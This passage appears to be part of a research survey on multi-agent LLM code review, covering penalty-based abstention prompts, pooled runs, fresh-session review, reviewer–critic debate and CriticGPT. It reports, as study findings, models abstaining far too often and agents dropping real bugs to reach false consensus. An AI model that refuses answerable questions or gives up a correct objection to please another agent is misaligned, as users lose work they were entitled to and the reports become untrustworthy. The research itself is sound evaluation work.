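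The prompts also contain plain instructions that could explain any change in behaviour. Ozten tells the finder to "cast a wide net" and gives the refuter a list of reasons for dismissing a bug, such as a guard elsewhere in the code or a path that never runs. Danpeg's description includes no comparison with the same prompts without the points. Testing the points properly would require that comparison, along with several penalty values to see whether the refuter's rejection rate changes with the penalty.

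### Tips, threats and penalties in prompts

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, offered models tips or threatened them before difficult benchmark questions and found no meaningful effect on overall performance, although Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had claimed that threats help. Search Engine Journal reported that performance on some questions improved by up to 36%, but Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

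This is evidence about skill, since the researchers measured benchmark performance. The points in a review prompt are meant to change how willing a model is to report or reject a finding, which could shift even if its skill stayed the same. Experiments on when models decline to answer are more relevant.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence target *t* in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. The refuter's rule has the same form. Calling a finding false corresponds to answering, confirming it corresponds to saying "I don't know", and the double penalty corresponds to a target of 2/3. The paper left open whether existing models would follow such targets.

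Kalai, who helped develop that proposal, later tested it with Nachum and other colleagues. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for four leading models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often as the stated target rose. But at targets equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

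The same experiment also compared the stated rule with a changed procedure, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives average scores with a one-point penalty for a mistake.

| Model | No change | Rule stated | Two answers compared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
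| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, so describing payoffs in a prompt can help. Comparing two answers helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than stating the rule did, and helped the other two models about as much. But it required extra model calls, while stating the rule added only a sentence to the prompt.

Other experiments found that models responded less to penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models seldom declined to answer even when penalties were high, and their scores became strongly negative. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made negligible difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer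 only if it is at least 99% sure. According to Moon's review of this research in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the penalties changed behaviour only partly.

Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), as Moon summarises it, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold for answering was 10%. The questions had four answer options, so even a blind guess would have met the threshold.

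### Wording against stakes

Moon's own experiment, on twelve versions of four small open models, separates the effect of the target number from the effect of the words around it. With a target of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. But raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

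Small wording changes had larger effects than large changes in the stakes. At the same 75% target, two paraphrases of the rule produced rates of 35% and 10%. A line that permitted abstaining without mentioning a target produced a rate of 55%.

To test whether the models failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the target to 1 for following it exactly, they averaged 0.04, and 0.18 when the problem was abstract and contained no question. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a question present, but the target still had little effect on how often they declined when they answered questions themselves.

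None of these was a frontier model, and the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more. The experiments also didn't involve refuting bug reports. Still, the results give little reason to think that the words "lose double" put a refuter's threshold near 1/3. The threshold may depend more on the names of the verdicts the refuter can choose from, or on a sentence telling it what to do when unsure, than on the size of the penalty.

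Explicit reasoning may help. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested prompts that state the points for right, wrong and refused answers. Moon reports that models chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. That supports asking the refuter for the calculation, as *hunter skeptic referee* does, instead of just stating the penalty. Training can go further. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) applied the penalties during training, which made the model's rate of declining to answer rise from about 19% to 49% as the confidence target rose.

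### Applying the threshold outside the model

A system can also apply the threshold in code instead of stating it in the prompt. The refuter estimates the chance that each finding is real, and the code drops findings that score below the threshold. If the estimates are accurate, each remaining finding has at least the threshold chance of being real.

Moon tried this with the question-answering models. A separate chat asked each model whether its answer was correct. Moon adjusted the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, then applied the target mechanically. The models' answers passed on 46% of questions at a target of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line, the share had stayed between 7% and 9% whatever the target. The mechanical rule also scored clearly higher at the 50% target, but its advantage was uncertain at 75% and tiny at 90%.

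The adjustment needs examples from the same kind of material it will be applied to. The rule, calibrated on one set of trivia questions, did worse than declining every question when Moon applied it to another set at the 75% target. In a test of a similar rule on one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat declining everything, but 200 were enough.

For a refuter, the labelled examples would be past findings that maintainers had confirmed or dismissed, preferably from the same project. Lower limits take more examples to set. Distinguishing a 3% chance from a 5% chance, for instance, takes roughly four times as many as distinguishing 30% from 40%. Maintainers who most fear missing a bug need the lowest limits, so they also need the most examples.

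## Finding as many real defects as possible

A threshold applied in code can only sort the findings it receives. If the finder leaves out a doubtful case, neither the refuter nor the judge will see it. Designers who can rely on a refuter therefore try to raise the finder's recall and accept more false alarms.

### Asking for doubtful cases

Instructions that suit a reviewer working alone can make a finder report fewer real defects. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that phrases such as "be conservative" in a prompt can lower recall, because the model may find bugs and then leave out those it considers too minor. For systems with a later filtering step, the guide recommends asking for every issue, however doubtful or small, with a confidence level and a severity for each. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the advice for a newer model. Neither guide gives figures for the effect.

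In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured the effect of adding one sentence to an AI auditor's instructions. The auditor read short Python functions written by a model from another developer and decided whether to block each one. All the functions had passed a set of visible tests; 110 failed a hidden set and 150 passed it. Telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised recall by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the share of correct functions it flagged by 21 points.

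Some reviewers also stop too early. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested review tools on 1,000 pull requests, half of which needed changes. A tool running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 38% of the known issues in pull requests that had one, but 9% in those that had five or more. By its recall figures, it found about half an issue per pull request, whether there were two, three or four to find. Such a finder will miss most of the problems in a bad change, so it makes sense to tell it to keep looking.

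### Running the search again

The simplest way to find more defects is to run the finder several times and pool the results. Suppose each of three runs has a recall of 0.5. If the runs miss defects independently, all three miss a given defect with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so their joint recall is 0.875. If they all find the same defects, their joint recall is still 0.5. In general, *k* independent runs with recall *r* have a joint recall of 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

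Real finders fall well short of that formula. Dong ran the auditor eight times. Zeng and colleagues merged ten reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) pooled five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which searched 20 open-source projects for 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed.

| Experiment | Runs | Recall of one run | Recall of all runs | If runs were independent |
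|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong | 8 | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Paina and colleagues | 5 | 15.9% | 26.7% | 58% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 10 | 13.9% | 30.4% | 78% |

This can happen even if the runs don't influence one another. Almost every run catches the easy defects and almost none catch the hardest, so repetition mostly helps with those in between. Dong's eighth reading still added about two points of recall, while the gains that Zeng and colleagues measured shrank after five reviews.

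Repetition also needs some randomness. Dong set a second auditor's temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to zero. Its verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective functions, so running it again was almost pointless. By contrast, Cursor's *Building Bugbot* describes an early version of the code editor's reviewer that made eight passes over each change and shuffled the order of the edits each time to prompt different lines of reasoning.

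Pooling also increases false alarms. After eight readings, Dong's auditor had flagged 16% of the correct functions. Twenty readings from three groups of models raised recall to 48% but flagged 36% of the correct functions. A defective function was then 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a correct one, compared with 1.9 times after eight readings, so a flag was weaker evidence of a defect. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by having a final model call merge the ten reviews and discard the suggestions it judged wrong. Precision stayed at about 17% while recall more than doubled.

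### Dividing up the code and the kinds of bug

A finder that has to search an entire project in one session reports very little. Paina and colleagues first asked agents to audit each project this way, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produced 86 findings across all 20 projects and caught 0.6% of the reference bugs. They then split the files into 740 groups and gave each group its own session, with a description of the project and a map of which functions call which. This produced 3,472 findings and caught 7.9% of the reference bugs. The split alone, with a minimal prompt, caught 5.3%.

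Precision fell from 17.4% to 5.8%, but the benchmark counts a finding as correct only if maintainers fixed that bug within 18 months. A panel of models checked samples from nine finders and confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no such fix, so most of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. The rate was clearly lower for three finders, including Sonnet 5, at between 64% and 73%.

Designers can also divide the search by type of bug, as Anthropic does with the parallel agents in its code review service. This should reduce overlap between finders, and it could help catch types of bug that several models tend to miss. In *PROBE*, wrong calculations and comparisons made up nearly twice as large a share of the findings as of maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a kind of input the code was supposed to support made up less than half as large a share. A finder assigned only to these unhandled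 inputs might correct some of that imbalance, but Paina and colleagues didn't test one.

Another option is to use different models, though the evidence is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. A reviewer running the same model in a fresh context found 56 of the errors, and one running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the roughly 96 expected if their findings were statistically independent. Two reviews by the Claude model found only 64 between them. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

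In *PROBE*, models agreed more about which bugs to report. Other models found a bug 87% of the time when all nine runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. Adding a second model after running the first many times may therefore reveal few new bugs, at least of the sort that maintainers fix.

### Seeing the rest of the code

Access to all of a project's files lets a finder check how a change affects code elsewhere, but it doesn't reliably raise recall. Zeng and colleagues compared a simple reviewer that saw only the change with an agent that could explore all the files. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent's recall was 23%, compared with 14% for the simple reviewer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent's recall was slightly lower than the simple reviewer's, at 19% compared with 21%. These models are old, and newer ones may make better use of the extra files.

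Wider access to the code may help more with rejecting false alarms. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 false alarms and attributed 48 to a failure to consider the surrounding code. One warned that a line might crash on a value of the wrong type, although the same change had explicitly given the value the right type. Even access to the full repository can be insufficient for finding some bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that searching only one repository misses the relationships between applications, where it says more bugs turn up than one might expect.

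### CriticGPT: a finder with a dial

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early specialised finder that OpenAI trained to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on such ratings, so errors that the raters miss can shape a model's behaviour. CriticGPT read a question and an answer containing code, then quoted passages from the answer and commented on what was wrong with each.

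To produce training material, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although it didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a *reward model* to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT further to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

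This training made the critic more cautious. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally, it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues blamed both its caution and the smaller amount of computing that went into its training. They made up for this with a search at the time of use. The program forced CriticGPT to begin a new quotation, sampled four ways of continuing, kept the two that the reward model liked best, and repeated this for four rounds. It then chose among the resulting 28 critiques by this score:

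- score = reward model's rating + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a critique with two highlighted passages and 0.4 to one with five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. Raising the bonus catches more bugs but also invents more, and it requires no retraining. In the experiments, the four bonus settings produced critiques with two to five highlighted passages on average. The program applies the bonus when choosing a critique, so the model doesn't need to understand it, as it would with points in a bug-hunting prompt.

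When code contained inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. On natural bugs that a person had already noticed, raters preferred CriticGPT 63% of the time. These bugs were easier for people to spot and differed from those CriticGPT was trained on. McAleese and colleagues noticed that CriticGPT had learned in training to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On both sets, it reported far more nitpicks and nonexistent problems than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT.

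In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments or add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often, so in practice they acted mainly as refuters. The combined critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques that people wrote alone. Lowering the bonus would also have reduced the invented problems, but it would have made the critiques less thorough. The teams achieved a better balance between thoroughness and invented problems than CriticGPT did alone at any setting of the bonus.

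### Asking one agent to do both jobs

*CR-Bench*, the March 2026 benchmark, compared a finder that reviews code in a single pass with one that also revises its own list of defects. Pereira and colleagues built the benchmark from bugs that developers had already fixed. They traced the faulty lines in each fix to the pull request that had introduced them, and dropped cases that involved more than one pull request. A language model then judged whether a careful reviewer could have caught the bug in that pull request. This left 584 cases, and the agents were tested on a manually checked subset of 174.

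The self-revising agent was first instructed to report only issues it was confident were real. Its revision prompt then made finding missed bugs the first priority and removing obvious false alarms the second, with the instruction "When in doubt, KEEP the issue." For both models, revising raised recall but lowered the ratio of useful comments to noise. The table gives the approximate counts behind those rates.

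| Model and agent | Known bugs found | Other valid comments | Noise comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 | 1,060 | 220 |
| GPT-5.2, self-revising | 57 | 680 | 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 32 | 650 | 230 |
| GPT-5-mini, self-revising | 48 | 670 | 790 |

The smaller model produced about 35 additional noise comments for each extra bug it found, compared with 16 for GPT-5.2. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had difficulty determining when there was nothing left to find.

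An agent with both jobs has to decide which matters more, and the prompt here favoured recall. The noise doesn't prove that one agent can't filter its own findings, because a prompt that favoured precision might have produced the opposite result. The two agents also started from different prompts, so the revision may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test of splitting the roles would be to give the self-revising agent's list to a separate refuter and compare the results, but Pereira and colleagues did not do this.

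### What over-reporting costs

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes to sort through the findings. The five Muse Spark runs in *PROBE* produced a total of about 42,000 before merging. Many of the real defects among them would be of little use to the maintainers. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

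Many findings are also duplicates. The software company Comfy had four models review each code change twice, and its *How we got four rival AI labs to fight* describes the eight raw reviews as noisy and "double-counted". Comfy now has a single judge combine them. If duplicates aren't merged, the refuter has to examine the same claim several times, and a mistake that several finders share can look like independent confirmation.

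Repetition can still be informative. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs of a vulnerability finder reported 243 different locations, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared models' reports with those of its own scanner. Of the reports that matched the scanner's, 85% recurred in all five runs. Of the rest, only 14% did, and half appeared just once. Some of these may have been real bugs that the scanner missed, but if most were false, pooling runs would add false alarms faster than real bugs. Cursor's early reviewer dropped any bug that only one pass had reported, which must have removed some real bugs too.

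When there are more false alarms, more of them also get past the refuter. The table assumes a program with ten defects and finders that each report five of those defects and 20 false alarms. It also assumes the refuter from the earlier example, which rejects 15% of real findings and 90% of false ones. In both cases with three finders, no two finders raise the same false alarm.

| Finders | Real found | False alarms | Precision after refuting | Recall after refuting | F1 |
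|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Three, missing defects independently | 8.75 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Three, finding mostly the same defects | 6 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

In the last row, two extra finders find one more real defect and raise 40 more false alarms. Four of those remain after refuting, and F1 is lower than with a single finder. The extra finders could still be worth using for security holes, where finding one more real defect may justify reading four more false reports.

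The table also assumes that the refuter stays equally strict when the list is longer and the findings are weaker. It may not, especially if it can see how the finder reached its conclusions. Song describes an earlier three-stage pilot in which a worker's output went to a verifier and then to a director. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only agreed with them.

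## What the refuter sees and how it must answer

Hiding earlier conclusions from a later stage is the obvious way to stop it from simply agreeing with them. A designer also has to decide whether the finder and refuter may answer each other, and what the refuter must supply before its objection counts.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model reviews work better when it can't see the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each. A function for counting business days, for example, treated Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

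| What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole original conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole original conversation and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A second review in the same session was the worst option. It raised 4.4 false alarms per piece, compared with 3.1 in a fresh session, and found fewer of the real errors.

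The fresh session's lead over a single review in the original session is small enough to be due to chance. The first version of the paper also reported a clear lead in this comparison, but Song withdrew that claim after rechecking the records and excluding one run. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs, and it tied with the repeated review in the third.

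Language also complicates the comparison, because the model reviewed in Korean when it continued the original conversation and in English when it started a new one. English may have helped it reason, but the program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of those errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores. The experiment therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but does not show that a single fresh review beats a single review by the author.

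Of the four reviewers, the one that also saw the original request is most like a refuter that knows what the code is for. It did worse than the reviewer that saw only the work, although this difference could also be chance (p = 0.057).

### Why the original conversation gets in the way

Song suggests several reasons. The conversation contains the model's justifications for its choices, and a reviewer that reads them tends to accept them again. Models also tend to agree with what is already in front of them and to rate their own output highly. They overlook more in long texts, and a production conversation can exceed 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 5,000 for a review of the finished work. Song's experiment can't separate these explanations.

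Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to isolating the effect of the conversation. They had models write fixes for real software issues and rate how likely each fix was to be correct, then ran tests to see which fixes worked. When the model rated the fix in a new conversation, a working fix outscored a failing one in 99% of pairs. The figure fell to 92% when the model was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in one response. The main change was that models rated their failing fixes more generously.

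Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In a related test with insecure code, ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. A designer who uses one model for both roles therefore gains little by disguising where a finding came from, and more by moving the finding to a new session.

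In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the model was on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in its own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Reasoning models, which often see examples of self-correction in training, showed little or no gap.

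These errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. So a model misses most of its own mistakes even in a new session, perhaps because it doesn't know enough to recognise them. A refuter from another model family might know enough to catch them.

### How much to hand over

Other kinds of context can also lower a reviewer's recall. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, compared eight models' reviews of pull requests with the comments that human reviewers had made. All eight did best when they saw only the change and a short summary. They did worse when Kumar added information about the surrounding code, and worse still with information about the tests. Kumar blames diluted attention, but the fullest version was only about 2,500 tokens and the shortest 2,000, so length alone probably doesn't explain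 the drop.

This result concerns finding errors. For rejecting false alarms, Zeng and colleagues' evidence suggests that it helps instead to see more of the surrounding code. A refuter with search tools can look up the code relevant to a claim, so nobody has to guess in advance which parts of the project it will need.

It is less clear how much of the finder's reasoning to pass on. Agarwal's refuters see only the claim. But a vulnerability may depend on five steps in a particular order, and a refuter that isn't shown them might reject a real finding because it failed to reconstruct them. A reasonable compromise would be to pass on the claim, the lines it cites and the ordered steps, but not the finder's confidence or arguments. Neither Song nor Khullar and colleagues tested this, because their reviewers judged the work itself instead of another reviewer's findings.

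### Asking questions and reviewing again

Human reviewers often ask the author why something works the way it does, then look again. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tried this on the same 30 pieces of work. A reviewer in a fresh session reported errors and wrote questions. Another session, which saw only the work and the questions, answered as the author. A third read the work, questions and answers, and looked for further errors.

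Song compared this procedure with a single review and with two other kinds of second round, one where the reviewer saw only the earlier questions and one where the reviewer started afresh. The counts in the table are averages per piece of work, out of five planted errors.

| Procedure | Real errors found | False alarms | Duplicates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.297 | 0.529 | 0.376 |
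| Second round with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.197 | 0.591 | 0.293 |
| Second round with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.204 | 0.607 | 0.303 |
| Second round from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.168 | 0.620 | 0.263 |

Questions and answers raised recall by 0.08 but produced 62% more false alarms, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. For half of the pieces, the second round found nothing new that was real. (The scores are higher than in Song's first experiment because a new matching program copes better with Korean word endings.)

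One of Song's two explanations is *false positive pressure*. The first round has already found the easy errors, so a reviewer told to find more begins to speculate. In one case the reviewer produced seven new findings, of which one was real. The others included guesses about performance, style suggestions and hypothetical edge cases.

The other is *review target drift*, in which the reviewer starts to criticise the conversation instead of the work. In one pilot case, three of four new findings were complaints about the author's answers, such as a type mismatch in a fix the author had suggested. This was partly caused by the prompt, which included an instruction to check the answers. Song changed the prompt to say that the answers were for reference only, but false alarms in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. Drift can't be the main problem, because the second round from scratch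 included no conversation and still produced the most false alarms.

Some of the drop in F1 comes from the scoring, which counts duplicates against precision. If a program merged the duplicates before scoring, the averages in the table imply an F1 of about 0.41 for one review and 0.37 with questions and answers. The second round would still do worse, but the gap would be a little over half as large.

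Song concludes that the best number of rounds is one, but that may not hold when a refuter checks the findings afterwards. F1 would be about 0.58 after one review and 0.61 after the round of questions and answers if a program merged the duplicates and the refuter from the earlier examples then filtered both sets of findings equally well.

Song suggests using extra computing time to run three independent reviews and keep the findings that at least two report, which raised F1 to 0.393. A later review can also help if it has a different task. When Song had fresh sessions review a draft of *Cross-Context Review*, the first found 15 errors, including numbers that didn't match between the abstract and the tables. A later session that focused on the bibliography found invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 reference entries.

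### A reviewer and a critic who must agree

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, let two agents argue over a review before anyone acts on it. (This is a different design from the bug-hunting prompt of the same name.) Their reviewer is a finder. Their critic is mainly a refuter, although its instructions also ask it to name any bugs that the reviewer missed. The procedure has five steps:

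1. The main agent writes a version of the code, then leaves it alone while the others discuss it.
2. The reviewer reads the code, lists its bugs and ends with a verdict of "approve" or "needs changes".
3. A new critic receives the same code and the review. It considers whether each reported bug is real, adds any that are missing and ends with "agree" or "disagree".
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review, which goes to another new critic. This continues until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
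5. The main agent edits the code to fix the agreed bugs, and the process restarts with the new version.

Steps 2 to 4 form the *inner loop*, which changes only the review, and step 5 belongs to the *outer loop*, which changes the code. The main agent can't act on a complaint until the critic has examined it. The process ends only when the reviewer finds nothing wrong at first reading and the critic agrees at once, so any disagreement leads to another version. Each critic is a new session, but it reads the earlier exchange, so its context isn't strictly fresh.

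Qiu and Gill tested the procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard. They compared it with simpler methods and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| The author reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
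| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Using one or two reviewers without a critic made no real difference. Adversarial Review solved about ten more problems than no review, eight of them hard. The critic may not explain the whole gain, because Adversarial Review kept revising until a version passed without argument, while the methods with one or two reviewers allowed a single revision and MARS allowed two rounds.

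On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, the procedure solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for no review. Its 13-issue lead over MARS could be chance. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as working without review.

In two cases from that test, the critic caught one of the reviewer's mistakes and missed another. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a chart also erased settings that it should have kept. The other methods restored the settings afterwards, and their patches failed the tests. The reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it, and the main agent removed the step that erased the settings. In the astronomy library astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The issue didn't mention this, but the critic failed to reject the question as irrelevant. The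 main agent wrote extra code to handle it, and the patch failed the hidden tests. A refuter in that position has to check whether a problem is part of the job as well as whether it could occur.

### False consensus

The procedure did badly when Qiu and Gill used its inner loop to review other people's code. They tested it on 100 pull requests from Kumar's benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to match the comments to those of human reviewers. It scored an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two independent reviewers.

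In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three vague worries. The critic agreed with everything and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step then turned each item into a separate comment, and the GPT-5.2 judge classified three of the five comments as fabricated.

In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer answered with a confident general argument that cited no code. The critic then withdrew its objection, and the bug was dropped from the review, though MARS caught it. The critic was in effect acting as the finder and the reviewer as the refuter. The weaker argument won because the prompts pushed the two agents to agree.

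Qiu and Gill call this *false consensus*. Larger experiments, in which several models debate questions with known answers, have also found it. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 23.9% of them. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of three agents for twelve rounds. Of the groups that began divided, 94 to 99% ended in agreement if they debated, compared with about 36% if each agent reconsidered alone. Such agreement doesn't mean the answers are better. In one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model that corrected themselves alone were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for copies that debated.

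Persuasion may explain little of the agreement that follows debate. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, but most of the effect remained when agents merely reconsidered or saw one another's answers without the arguments. Substituting a verifier's vote corrected errors before the debate but had no effect afterward. A system that lets its finder and refuter talk should therefore record their separate verdicts before they do, so the judge can see where they disagreed.

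Fresh sessions don't prevent this kind of surrender and may encourage it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. A refuter that has to defend an objection over several rounds probably needs to see that objection, even if it should form the objection before seeing the finder's reasoning.

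### What counts as a refutation

To address the two failures, Qiu and Gill changed the prompts so that the critic had to choose among three verdicts and the reviewer had to respond to each in a particular way.

| Critic's verdict | What the critic must supply | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Nothing | Keep every finding unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | Code that contradicts the finding | Revise or drop the finding |
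| Disagree, as a concern | A reason for doubt, without contradicting code | Cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding |

In the profile-picture example, a critic who cites the line that rejects pictures less than one pixel wide has supplied evidence, while one who replies that nobody would upload such a picture has only raised a concern. The concern can't remove the finding by itself, but the reviewer must then look for proof and might discover the import tool that skips the check. This resembles the right of reply in Fluet and Lanzi's model.

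With the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. It's hard to tell how much of this came from the demand for evidence, because the new prompts also barred the reviewer from merging or dropping findings once the critic agreed, and required it to include any missed bug that the critic added. That last requirement could have kept the bug lost in the second case without any rule about citations, though it could also let in more of the kind of speculation that spoiled the first. Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark they then tested it on, and they ran SWE-bench Verified with the old prompts. The lead over two independent reviewers is only 0.03 on 100 pull requests, so the result needs repeating on new material.

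*The Consistency Illusion* (2026) offers some independent support for the idea. It describes debates in which each agent had to state a claim and the ground for it. After an ordinary debate, 5.0% of the agents in agreement had no identifiable reasoning left in their answers. With the requirement, the figure was 0.3%. These figures show whether agents gave reasons, not whether the reasons were good.

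The rule also doesn't cover a finding that the reviewer can neither confirm nor refute from the code, which will be common when the answer depends on how people use the program. Maintainers who worry about missing bugs would keep such findings and label them unproven, while overworked maintainers might drop them. The prompt calls for a citation to code in the change itself, although the line that settles the matter is often in another file. A citation can also be accurate but insufficient, like the one to the upload page's check.

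### Settling findings instead of adding to them

Song's second round and Qiu and Gill's revised inner loop both involve an exchange about a review. Song told the reviewer to find new errors, so it could succeed only by making the list longer. In Qiu and Gill's revised loop, the critic and reviewer instead spend most of their effort deciding what to do with the findings they already have.

*More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of spending extra computing time on reviews of AI research papers. Both started from a system that produces a long list of criticisms. One repeated the search. The other went through the list and recorded, for each criticism, the strongest evidence for and against it and what would settle the matter. It then kept, narrowed, merged or removed each criticism before searching for omissions. Both used about the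 same number of model calls on 271 papers that the researchers had not used in development.

| Procedure | Calls per paper | Criticisms shown | Papers with an unjustified major criticism | Papers with a major omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 8 | 17.6 | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| Repeated search | 24 | 21.9 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
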